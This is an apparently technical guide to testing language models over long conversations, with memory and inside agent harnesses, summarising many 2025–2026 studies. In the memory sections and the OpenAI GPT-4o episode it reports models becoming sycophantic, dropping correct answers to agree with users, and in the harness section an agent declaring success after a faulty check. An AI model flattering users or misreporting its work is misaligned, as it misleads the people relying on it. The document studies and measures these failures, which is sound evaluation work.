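Average ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), gives the fall in ability as 15%. Over several turns, the gap between a good and a bad run of the same task averaged about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently.

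However, the measure of ability can stay high even when a model usually fails. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an ability of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only two, its ability by the usual percentile calculation is still 100, and the whole loss counts as unreliability. A small fall in ability can therefore accompany a large fall in users' success rate.

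In the conversations, models tended to attempt a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build later answers on these attempts, which may explain why they did worse. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their answers were 33% longer, which left room for more assumptions. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, didn't fix the problem either. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with the complete prompt but about 30 over several turns.

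### Newer models on the same test

Three reruns from 2026 found the same problem in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team measured an average fall of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article describes the baseline as accuracy when all the pieces are given in one message. If so, the 33% should be compared with about 36% for the 2025 models instead of 39%, which makes the improvement smaller.

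*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger fall. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete prompts and 48.5% when the prompts were split into pieces over several turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The researchers revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing order can't explain the result.

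*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported falls across all six tasks of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so differences in method can change the result by more than the gap between old and new models. Comparing models within the September study avoids this problem, but it doesn't show steady improvement. The two newest models lost the least, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, both released after GPT-4o, lost 21.1 and 22.4 points, more than GPT-4o did. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete prompts but not the smallest fall.

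*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that scores also fall on questions that require combining several facts, both with and without a search for relevant documents. Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points when given complete questions, but lost the whole lead when the questions were spread over several turns. On *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The *ToolTurns* result is weaker evidence because the judge did not have the tool results from earlier requests and may have marked down answers that relied on them.

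Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to users' ambiguity and argue that bigger models can't solve it because the missing information isn't in the context. That may be true of real conversations, but in this test the pieces together contain everything the model needs, and models do well when they get all the pieces in one message. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own behaviour with complete prompts largely closed the gap. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. These models did better than models trained on full histories, even when both received the full history in the test.

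### The influence of the model's own earlier answers

Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that listed every piece again. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four tasks, compared with 59.1 without that message and 90.9 when the list was the only message. The model had the full list in both of the higher-scoring cases, so the 14-point gap between them probably comes from the earlier conversation.

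Huang and colleagues give an example from a real chat. A user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a distance setting that was wrong for t-SNE when its earlier answer was in the context, but wrote correct code without that answer.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier answers affect its final one by replacing each earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged", resending the same user messages and having the model write a new final answer. Average scores rose by only 2.7 points, but scores on tool calls rose by 22.3. Scores on code fell by 13.3 points, perhaps because later requests built on code the model had already written. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

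They also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Trying several replacements per conversation makes it more likely that one will help by chance, and when the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest effects, only 43 had the same direction in all three runs. Compared with plain reruns on one model, replacements still raised scores by 8.5 points on average. How far back an answer was in the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help, so deleting the oldest answers first is a poor way to remove harmful ones.

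A summary of the conversation can leave out earlier mistakes, but only if its author knows what to leave out. In Liu and colleagues' test, an ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6% to 54.7% but lowered its score on database queries. In a second method, a model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, following rules learned from earlier failures, such as taking figures only from the user's messages and ignoring the assistant's guesses. These rewrites raised GPT-4o-mini's average to 73.9% and GPT-5.2's from 48.5% to 72.6%.

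### Length without extra turns

A conversation with more turns is usually also longer, and the added text might by itself make the answers worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports lower scores in longer contexts even when the relevant text is at the beginning and end, where models use it best. Scores also fell when nothing in the added text could distract the model. There were exceptions, such as Gemini's score on school mathematics, which rose 8.6% at 30,000 tokens.

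Researchers can remove distraction by masking the filler, so that it takes up positions in the context but the model can't read it. However, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) shows that masking can itself lower accuracy. In a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% with visible filler but 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training, so some of the earlier result may come from the gaps.

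Irrelevant text therefore seems to do little harm when the model only has to find a fact. Its effect on harder tasks is still unclear, because the November study didn't test general-knowledge questions with visible filler beyond 4,000 tokens. At about that length, even blank space lowered one small model's accuracy to 36%.

The content of the conversation history probably matters more than its length. When Li and colleagues replaced each original answer with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same number of words, scores rose by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 points when they used the word once. A long conversation about one task is full of old drafts and figures that have since been corrected, which are much easier than unrelated text to confuse with the current request.

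### Instructions, agreement and safety in long conversations

A model can also answer correctly while ignoring a rule the user set earlier, such as "use metric units". Laban and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so rules from the middle of a conversation are at particular risk. A tester can check each rule separately after every answer to see which one the model dropped and when, which a single score at the end doesn't show.

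Models may also start to agree with the user too readily. In a 2023 experiment, Laban and other colleagues found that models became less accurate after a user challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" The experiment shows the effect of pressure, but not whether that effect grows as the conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a model that offers a correction when agreeing wouldn't help, but gives no results for long conversations. A tester can make the same mistaken objection at turn 2 and turn 30 and count how often the model abandons a right answer. The test also needs justified objections, because a model that never changes its mind would otherwise get a perfect score.

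OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safety safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The gains it later reported for GPT-5.5 Instant came from tests that spanned several conversations. These results suggest improvement, but they don't show how much worse a model responds to a particular message late in a conversation than at the start. To measure that, testers would need to send the same message at both points.

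### When another model takes over

There are few experiments on what happens when a router or fallback changes the model in the middle of a conversation. In the most direct one, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had nine models finish each other's conversations. Model $A$ wrote every answer except the last, and model $B$ wrote the last one. The researchers compared the score with that of $B$ writing the whole conversation:

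$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \bar s_{A \to B} - \bar s_{B \to B}$$

The researchers used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In the first, the model answers ten questions about a passage. The second adds rules about format and wording over three turns, and the model succeeds only if it follows them all. With 72 pairs of different models, chance alone should produce about four significant differences on each benchmark, but the researchers found 16 on the first and 18 on the second.

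Switching models sometimes helped. GPT-5-nano met all the rules 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier answers than when it had written them itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse when GPT-5-nano had written them. Part of these effects may come from how well the first model followed the early rules, since the final score covers the accumulated rules. On the passage questions, models sometimes stuck to the previous model's answers instead of rechecking the passage, even though it was still in the context.

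Switching models can improve the last answer even when $\Delta$ is negative, so an operator also needs to know how the first model scores when it finishes its own conversations. On the passage questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.774 after its own answers and 0.730 after GPT-5-nano's. But GPT-5-nano scored 0.689 when it finished its own conversations, so switching to DeepSeek still gave a better last answer.

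The experiment covers only one answer after the switch, while a Claude conversation that falls back to another model can continue on that model for many turns. Xu and colleagues' budget router can change models at every turn, but its tests measure overall quality and cost and can't isolate the effect of the handover. A product avoids the problem by varying one model's reasoning effort instead. OpenAI says the change to GPT-5.6 Sol should make moving to higher effort feel like the same model taking longer, with no change in tone.

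### Running the test

A tester can separate these effects by giving the system the same tasks in different conversations. Each row below changes one thing from the version in the second column.

| Version | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces listed in one message | Complete prompt | Rewording |
| One piece per message | Pieces listed in one message | Spreading the task over turns |
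| One piece per message, with earlier answers made neutral | One piece per message | The influence of earlier answers |
| Unrelated talk, then the complete prompt | Complete prompt | Unrelated history and its length |
| Rules, unrelated talk, then the rest of the task | Unrelated talk, then the complete prompt | Forgetting early rules |
| Rules, unrelated talk, compaction, then the rest of the task | The same conversation without compaction | Losses in the summary |
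| One piece per message, with another model writing the last answer | One piece per message | The change of model |

The tasks need answers that a program or a careful grader can check. The unrelated conversation should contain user messages and model answers, and be about as long as the conversations that reveal the task in pieces. Model version, reasoning effort and tools should stay fixed, with memory of earlier conversations turned off. Ten runs per task, as in the original experiment, show the average and the spread.

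Suppose a system solves 90% of tasks when given the complete prompt, 88% when the prompt is split into a list of pieces, 66% when the pieces come one turn at a time, and 87% when unrelated conversation comes first. Most of the loss then comes from spreading the task over turns, and a larger context window is unlikely to help. If the system instead solved 66% after unrelated conversation, the tester should look at how the application cuts or compacts the history.

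Testers should usually score the final answer, because the user may not know that an earlier attempt was better. The simulated user also affects the result. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users may change their minds or never supply a missing detail. Liu and colleagues object that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, which would make the test too harsh. A tester can run the fixed messages first, so that every version gets the same information, and then repeat a sample of the conversations with people who are free to object.

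## Testing what memory of earlier conversations does

The tests in the previous section turn memory off, so everything in the model's context about the user comes from the current conversation. With memory on, the context also includes notes that users may not see, based on remarks they may have forgotten making. The warfarin note in the medicine example improves the answer, but a note that the user thinks warnings about drug interactions are exaggerated could make it worse.

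### How a memory reaches the model

Products keep memories in several forms. Explicit notes are short statements such as "the user takes warfarin". A written profile is a summary of the user that a model revises as new conversations arrive. Some products also keep past chats in full and search them for relevant passages. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the process as extraction followed by retrieval:

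$$M = \text{Extract}(D) \qquad R(x) = \text{Retrieve}(x, M)$$

Here $D$ is the user's past conversations, $M$ is the stored memory and $x$ is the new request. The retrieved items $R(x)$ become part of the context $c$, and the model then answers as usual.

Extraction can happen during a conversation or in a background job. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it mostly saved what users asked it to remember, according to IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026). A year later OpenAI added a background process called Dreaming, which picks out relevant information from past chats without being asked. The version released in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes, according to Gangwar's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026). A tester who plants a fact therefore has to check that the product has stored it before asking about it.

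The simplest form of retrieval is to add every note to every conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts extracted by users as evidence that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Other systems select notes by comparing their embeddings with that of the request, or have a second model choose. The answering model can also search the notes itself through a tool call. Anthropic offers developers such a tool, which lets Claude read and write files that the developer's application stores.

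How a system retrieves a memory affects where that memory enters the context. Memories found by search arrive as tool results, while a fixed set of notes usually goes into the system prompt. A user's passing remark, once saved as a note, can therefore appear beside the company's own instructions, in the part of the context that models learn to prioritize.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

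The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Personal Intelligence*. Some features depend on the user's plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can use | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Notes sorted by topic, and past chats on paid plans | Saved instructions, past chats and Google apps such as Gmail and Photos |
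| When it stores information | Continually updates a broad summary; an older version keeps a list of separate items | Saves topics during the chat | Saves notes when the user adds them or asks; past chats stay available |
| How it finds past information | Looks for relevant context when that seems likely to improve the answer | Searches past chats with a visible tool call | Judges whether instructions, chats or apps would help |

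The companies also treat sensitive information differently. Claude's memory leaves out health, religion and politics by default, and it never stores some details, such as government ID numbers, even if the user asks. ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that the user mentions.

ChatGPT and Gemini can show which memories they used in an answer, but this information is unreliable as test data. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list of sources may leave out some factors that shaped an answer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini sometimes shows its "saved info" label by mistake. A tester therefore has to compare answers with and without the memory.

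### Whether the system recalls the right thing

A tester has to check separately whether the system recalls the right information when an answer depends on it and whether memory changes answers that should be the same for everyone. For example, the answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" should be different if the user takes warfarin, but the answer to "Does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin?" should not depend on what the user believes.

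The best-known tests of recall, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, date from 2024 and consist of questions about long conversation histories. LoCoMo's public version has ten dialogues averaging 588 turns, spread over as many as 32 sessions. Its 1,986 questions include some about the order of events and some designed to mislead. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) used a version with ten options per question, so they needed no judge model. The system they tested answered 73.6% of questions correctly with Mem0, a commercial memory service, and 75.7% when it instead used model-written summaries of the conversations.

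A system can answer a question on such a test wrongly because it never found the information or because it found the information and misused it. Xiang and colleagues separated these cases on LongMemEval, LoCoMo and two newer benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, retrieval failed and the answer was wrong on 47.4% to 66.1% of all questions. The system retrieved enough evidence and still answered wrongly on only 5.8% to 13.7% of all questions. Scores on these benchmarks therefore depend mostly on search and are weak evidence of what a model does with a retrieved memory.

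To test that directly, Pulipaka and colleagues put all the memories in the system prompt, so the models didn't need a search to find them. On 100 questions that needed at least one of the memories, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use all the relevant ones 2% of the time, GPT-5.2 23% and GPT-4o 53%.

Facts that change are harder to handle. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tasks, the user's preference changes during the history, and the system should follow the current one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 77.7% of the time when it received the whole history, but only 56.9% of the time with Mem0 and 51.4% with another memory system, LightMem. With the A-Mem memory system, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had both the old and new preferences in its context in almost 99% of cases, but answered correctly only 24% of the time. A tester should therefore plant a fact, change it in a later conversation, and check both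 what the system retrieves and which version the answer uses.

### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how sycophancy changes when a model knows something about the user. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 questions.

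The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each conflict became a short request for advice ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

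Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a model had written from that conversation. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
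| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Some of the change came from having any context at all, since unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

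The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model their earlier conversations made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could correctly infer a student's politics.

The researchers generated these profiles with a simple prompt because they couldn't access the memory features of commercial products through the API. The results show that a written profile can greatly increase agreement, but they don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's or Gemini's own memory.

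A little evidence comes from a live product, ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It mainly blamed changes in training, including greater use of feedback from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI added that memory had made the effects worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. The passage gives no figures. ChatGPT had also started drawing on past chats that month, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated using users' complaints.

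### Mistaken beliefs and irrelevant details

Bensal and colleagues tested what happens when a user expresses a mistaken belief in one conversation and asks a related question in another. They generated the first conversation with language models, from existing questions in science, medicine and ethics. The ethical questions were ones on which most people agree. Let $\hat y$ be the correct answer, $y^*$ the wrong answer that the user's belief supports, $y^0$ the model's answer without memory and $y$ its answer with memory. Their main measure is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's side:

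$$\text{Sycophancy} = P\big(y = y^* \mid y^0 = \hat y\big)$$

These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory services.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

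The first row shows how often an answer switches by chance when nothing has changed. Compared with that rate, the effect on science is small and the effect on ethics is very large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar increase, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the effect to extraction. A memory service may store what the user believed and leave out the assistant's reply explaining why it was wrong. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported the user or pushed back made almost no difference on the ethical questions, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction halved Mem0's rate to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted notes with summaries of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. Neither change reduced recall on LoCoMo, but the summaries had no way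 to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew.

Memories can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. For example, if a user whose profile mentions warfarin asks about ibuprofen for a sister, a model might wrongly assume that the sister takes warfarin. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for such errors on 200 questions paired with irrelevant memories, and the median failure rate was 53%. On another 200 questions, where the memories contained the user's beliefs or self-image and the answer should have been objective, the median failure rate was about 97%. GPT-5.2 did best on both sets, failing on 4% of the first and 59% of the second.

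These rates say little about how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also ran each question three times and counted it as failed if any one of the answers was bad. If every question had the same chance of failing on each run, a 53% failure rate would mean that only 22% of individual answers were bad:

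$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^3 \approx 0.53$$

In practice some questions fail much more consistently than others, so the share of bad answers would lie between 22% and 53%. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and checking whether the memories caused the failures. Giving each question another question's memories cut failures on the irrelevant-memory set by a factor of 2 to 12.

### When memory should change the answer

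A product without memory would avoid all of these failures, but users would have to repeat themselves, and the model's answers wouldn't account for the warfarin. Memory should also change some answers, such as recipes for a vegetarian or explanations for a beginner.

Memory can improve accuracy too. When users in Bensal and colleagues' simulations held correct beliefs, the memory services turned 38% to 43% of the model's wrong answers on science into right ones, and 72% to 87% of its wrong answers on ethics. But a good model has fewer wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. With Mem0 and an assistant that supported the user, correct notes fixed 38% of wrong science answers and 87% of wrong ethics answers, while mistaken notes spoiled 4% of right science answers and 44% of right ethics answers. Without memory, GPT-5.2 was right on 88% of the science questions and 95% of the ethics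 questions. For a model with that accuracy, memory would help on science only if more than about 44% of users' stored beliefs were correct, and on ethics only if more than about 90% were. This rough calculation assumes that users are equally likely to be right on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong.

Attempts to keep the benefits of memory and remove the harm usually involve a trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues filtered memories by how similar their embeddings were to the question. Their strictest filter cut failures caused by irrelevant memories from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter also removed useful memories. Letting a language model choose the memories harmed useful recall less but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

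Instructions have a similar problem. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the whole history in its context, the model got 31.6 points better at following evidence that conflicted with the user's preferences. But across the systems tested, scores on questions that called for personal advice fell by 13 to 21 points. A developer who tests only for sycophancy would miss this loss, so every test set needs some questions where memory should change the answer.

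### False entries, deletion and projects

A false entry in memory can do more damage than a mistake in one answer, because the application may add it to many later conversations. The entry might come from a joke, a misunderstanding or a fact that used to be true. Correcting the model in a chat may not change the stored entry, so a tester should plant a false fact, correct it, and ask about it again in a new conversation.

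Deletion works differently in each product. In ChatGPT, a saved memory and the chat it came from are separate, and the user has to delete both. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up. In Claude, a memory entry remains after the user deletes the conversation that produced it, so the user has to delete the entry itself. In Gemini, the user has to delete every chat that contains the information. A deletion test should therefore check each place the product might retrieve the information from, and allow time for the change to take effect.

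Projects, which are separate workspaces within an account, limit how far a memory entry can spread. Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory. ChatGPT offers a project-only setting that stops chats inside a project from drawing on chats outside it, and vice versa. If each client has a separate project, this keeps a false note about one client out of another's work, but the note can still affect every chat within its own project. To check the separation, a tester can plant a distinctive fact in one project and ask about it in another.

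### Comparing a blank account with one that has a profile

The most direct way to test memory is to ask the same questions on two accounts that differ only in memory. Both should have the same plan, region, model, reasoning effort and custom instructions. The tester builds a profile on one account through ordinary conversations, so that the test covers how the product extracts memories, and checks what the product has stored. The tester then asks each question on both accounts at about the same time, using a new conversation for each question.

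Asking the test questions can change the profile. In ChatGPT, a tester can avoid this by using temporary chats, which don't create or update memories. The user chooses at the start whether a temporary chat can read existing memories, so a tester can ask each question with and without memory from a single account. For questions about self-harm or violence, a separate blank account is still safer for the run without memory, because OpenAI may use limited context from earlier chats in high-risk situations even when personalisation is off.

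It also helps to ask each question twice on the blank account, which shows how many answers change by chance. A third account with an unrelated profile shows how much of the effect comes from having any profile at all. Jain and colleagues used unrelated conversations for the same purpose in their experiment.

A hypothetical test asks an AI system the same 500 questions from two accounts, one with a user profile and one blank. The answers shouldn't depend on the user. A grader who doesn't know which account produced an answer marks whether it supports the view in the profile. In 30 pairs, only the answer from the account with the profile supports that view. In 10 pairs, only the answer from the blank account does. Both answers get the same mark in the other 460 pairs. The net shift towards the user's view is 20 answers out of 500, or 4 percentage points.

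McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the pairs that changed. With $b$ changes towards the user's view and $c$ away from it, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

If memory made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a result at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time ($p \approx 0.002$). The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. If 130 answers had moved towards the user's view and 110 away from it, the net shift would still be 4 points, but chance could easily explain it, because the statistic would be 1.7 ($p \approx 0.2$).

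The calculation treats the 500 pairs as independent. If they all use the same profile, the result describes that profile and may not apply to other users. A better test would use fifty profiles with ten questions each and group the answers by profile in the analysis, as Jain and colleagues grouped theirs by participant.

When the right answer to a question depends on the user, the tester should score that question separately, by whether the answer uses the right memory. The tester also can't tell from the example whether the model changed its answer because of the profile or the profile led the product to choose a different model, so the tester should record which model answered whenever the product reveals it.

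## Testing what tools and the agent harness do

Memory puts text into the context before the model starts to answer. Tools add text while the model works and let it take actions such as editing a file or sending an email. How well the model uses tools depends partly on the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, so the same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

### The tool-call loop

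A developer offers the model a tool by putting a description of it in the context, with its name, a short explanation and the arguments it takes. A tool for reading files might take one argument, the file's path. Models learn in training to write a call in a fixed format when a tool would help. The call consists of ordinary tokens, so the model can misspell a path or leave out an argument, just as it can make a mistake in a sentence.

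The harness reads the call, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments match its description, and runs the operation. It then adds the call and its result to the context as text and runs the model again, as in the medicine example. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call. In this invented trace, a user has asked how many of October's invoices are unpaid.

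| Model call | What the model writes | What the harness does | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file: october.csv | Looks for the file | Error: no such file |
| 2 | List files | Lists the folder | 2026-09.csv, 2026-10.csv |
| 3 | Run command: count rows marked "unpaid" in 2026-10.csv | Runs the command | 14 |
| 4 | Fourteen of October's invoices are unpaid. | Finds no tool call and stops | None |

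The model guessed the wrong file name and recovered because the harness returned the error. If the harness had returned an empty result instead, the same model might have reported that October had no unpaid invoices.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness $h$ as three procedures. $C_h$ builds the context, $U_h$ carries out the model's actions and updates the record of the task, and $T_h$ decides when to stop. If $z_t$ is the record at step $t$, each turn of the loop is

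$$c_t = C_h(z_t) \qquad y_t \sim p_m(\cdot \mid c_t) \qquad z_{t+1} = U_h(z_t, y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is what the model writes. The loop repeats until $T_h$ ends it. Changing the harness leaves the model's distribution $p_m$ alone but can change every context the model receives.

### What a harness adds

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses that differ in all three procedures. PI gives the model four tools, while DeepSeek Harness (DSH) gives it 26. DSH compacts the history when the context window is 80% full. OpenHands stops after 500 steps, or earlier if it detects the model repeating itself, while PI has no step limit. openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes.

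Some harnesses also let the main agent hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own context. A sub-agent can read dozens of files and return a short report, so the main context stays small. But the sub-agent starts with only what the main agent passes to it, and the main agent receives only the report.

A harness can run its sub-agents on a smaller model to save money, much as some routers choose a model at each step. A score published under the large model's name then reflects the work of both models. *MedicalHarness* avoids this by using the same model for summaries and all other extra calls. A test can also mix models by accident. Li and colleagues were testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but in four of their tasks DeepSeek's standard fallback sent images to V4.1 Flash.

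Retries can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, all 20 calls succeed in 67% of runs. A harness whose retries halve the failures raises this to 82% with the same model:

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67 \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A retry can fix a passing fault, such as a dropped connection, but not a call with a missing argument. If every failure were a passing fault, one retry would cut the failure rate to 0.04% and more than 99% of runs would succeed. But retries can also do damage. If a payment goes through and only the confirmation gets lost, a retry makes the payment again.

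Agents can often recover from a failed call. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on two benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. The calculation therefore applies to failures that the agent doesn't notice or can't repair.

### The same model in different harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton, ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On some benchmarks, it compared a harness built for that benchmark with a general one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing bugs. The general one was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

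On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also report that two runs on this benchmark differed by only two percentage points in score, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. They give this as an example of how much the harness matters, but the runs also used different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the harness may explain only part of the difference in cost.

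Li and colleagues separated the effects of the model and the harness by running each of five models in each of four harnesses. Scores are the percentages of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that were solved. Spreads are the highest score minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Spread between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 27.0 |
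| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Spread between models | 54.0 | 42.9 | 54.0 | 46.0 | |

Scores differ more between models than between harnesses, largely because Kimi and DeepSeek solved so few of these tasks. But whether Claude or GPT scores higher depends on the harness. Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 in PI. Each task ran only once and is worth 1.6 points, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Chance is much less likely to explain Claude's 27-point spread across harnesses, which amounts to 17 tasks.

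Spending more didn't reliably help. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DSH, where it scored lower.

A harness's defaults can suit one model and hurt another. PI sets no time limit on commands, and in the logs, 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on their final command. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands. On an image-editing task under PI, Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit, and the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the problem and finished the task.

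The OpenHands harness ends a run when a model repeats a failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

Asking the model to check its work helped less than returning errors. openJiuwen's request to check every requirement appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench runs but decided the result in none of the matched pairs the researchers read. In one task, Kimi had to reproduce a game console's video output exactly. It compared frame 60 of its own output with frame 40 of the real output, found no difference and declared success. When the harness asked it to check again, it repeated the faulty comparison.

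A tester can catch some of these problems by recording whether each run ended properly, separately from whether the answer was right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, call the share of runs that end normally and leave something to grade the valid completion rate, $V$. If $\bar S$ is the average score of those runs, the score earned through valid completion is

$$J = V \times \bar S$$

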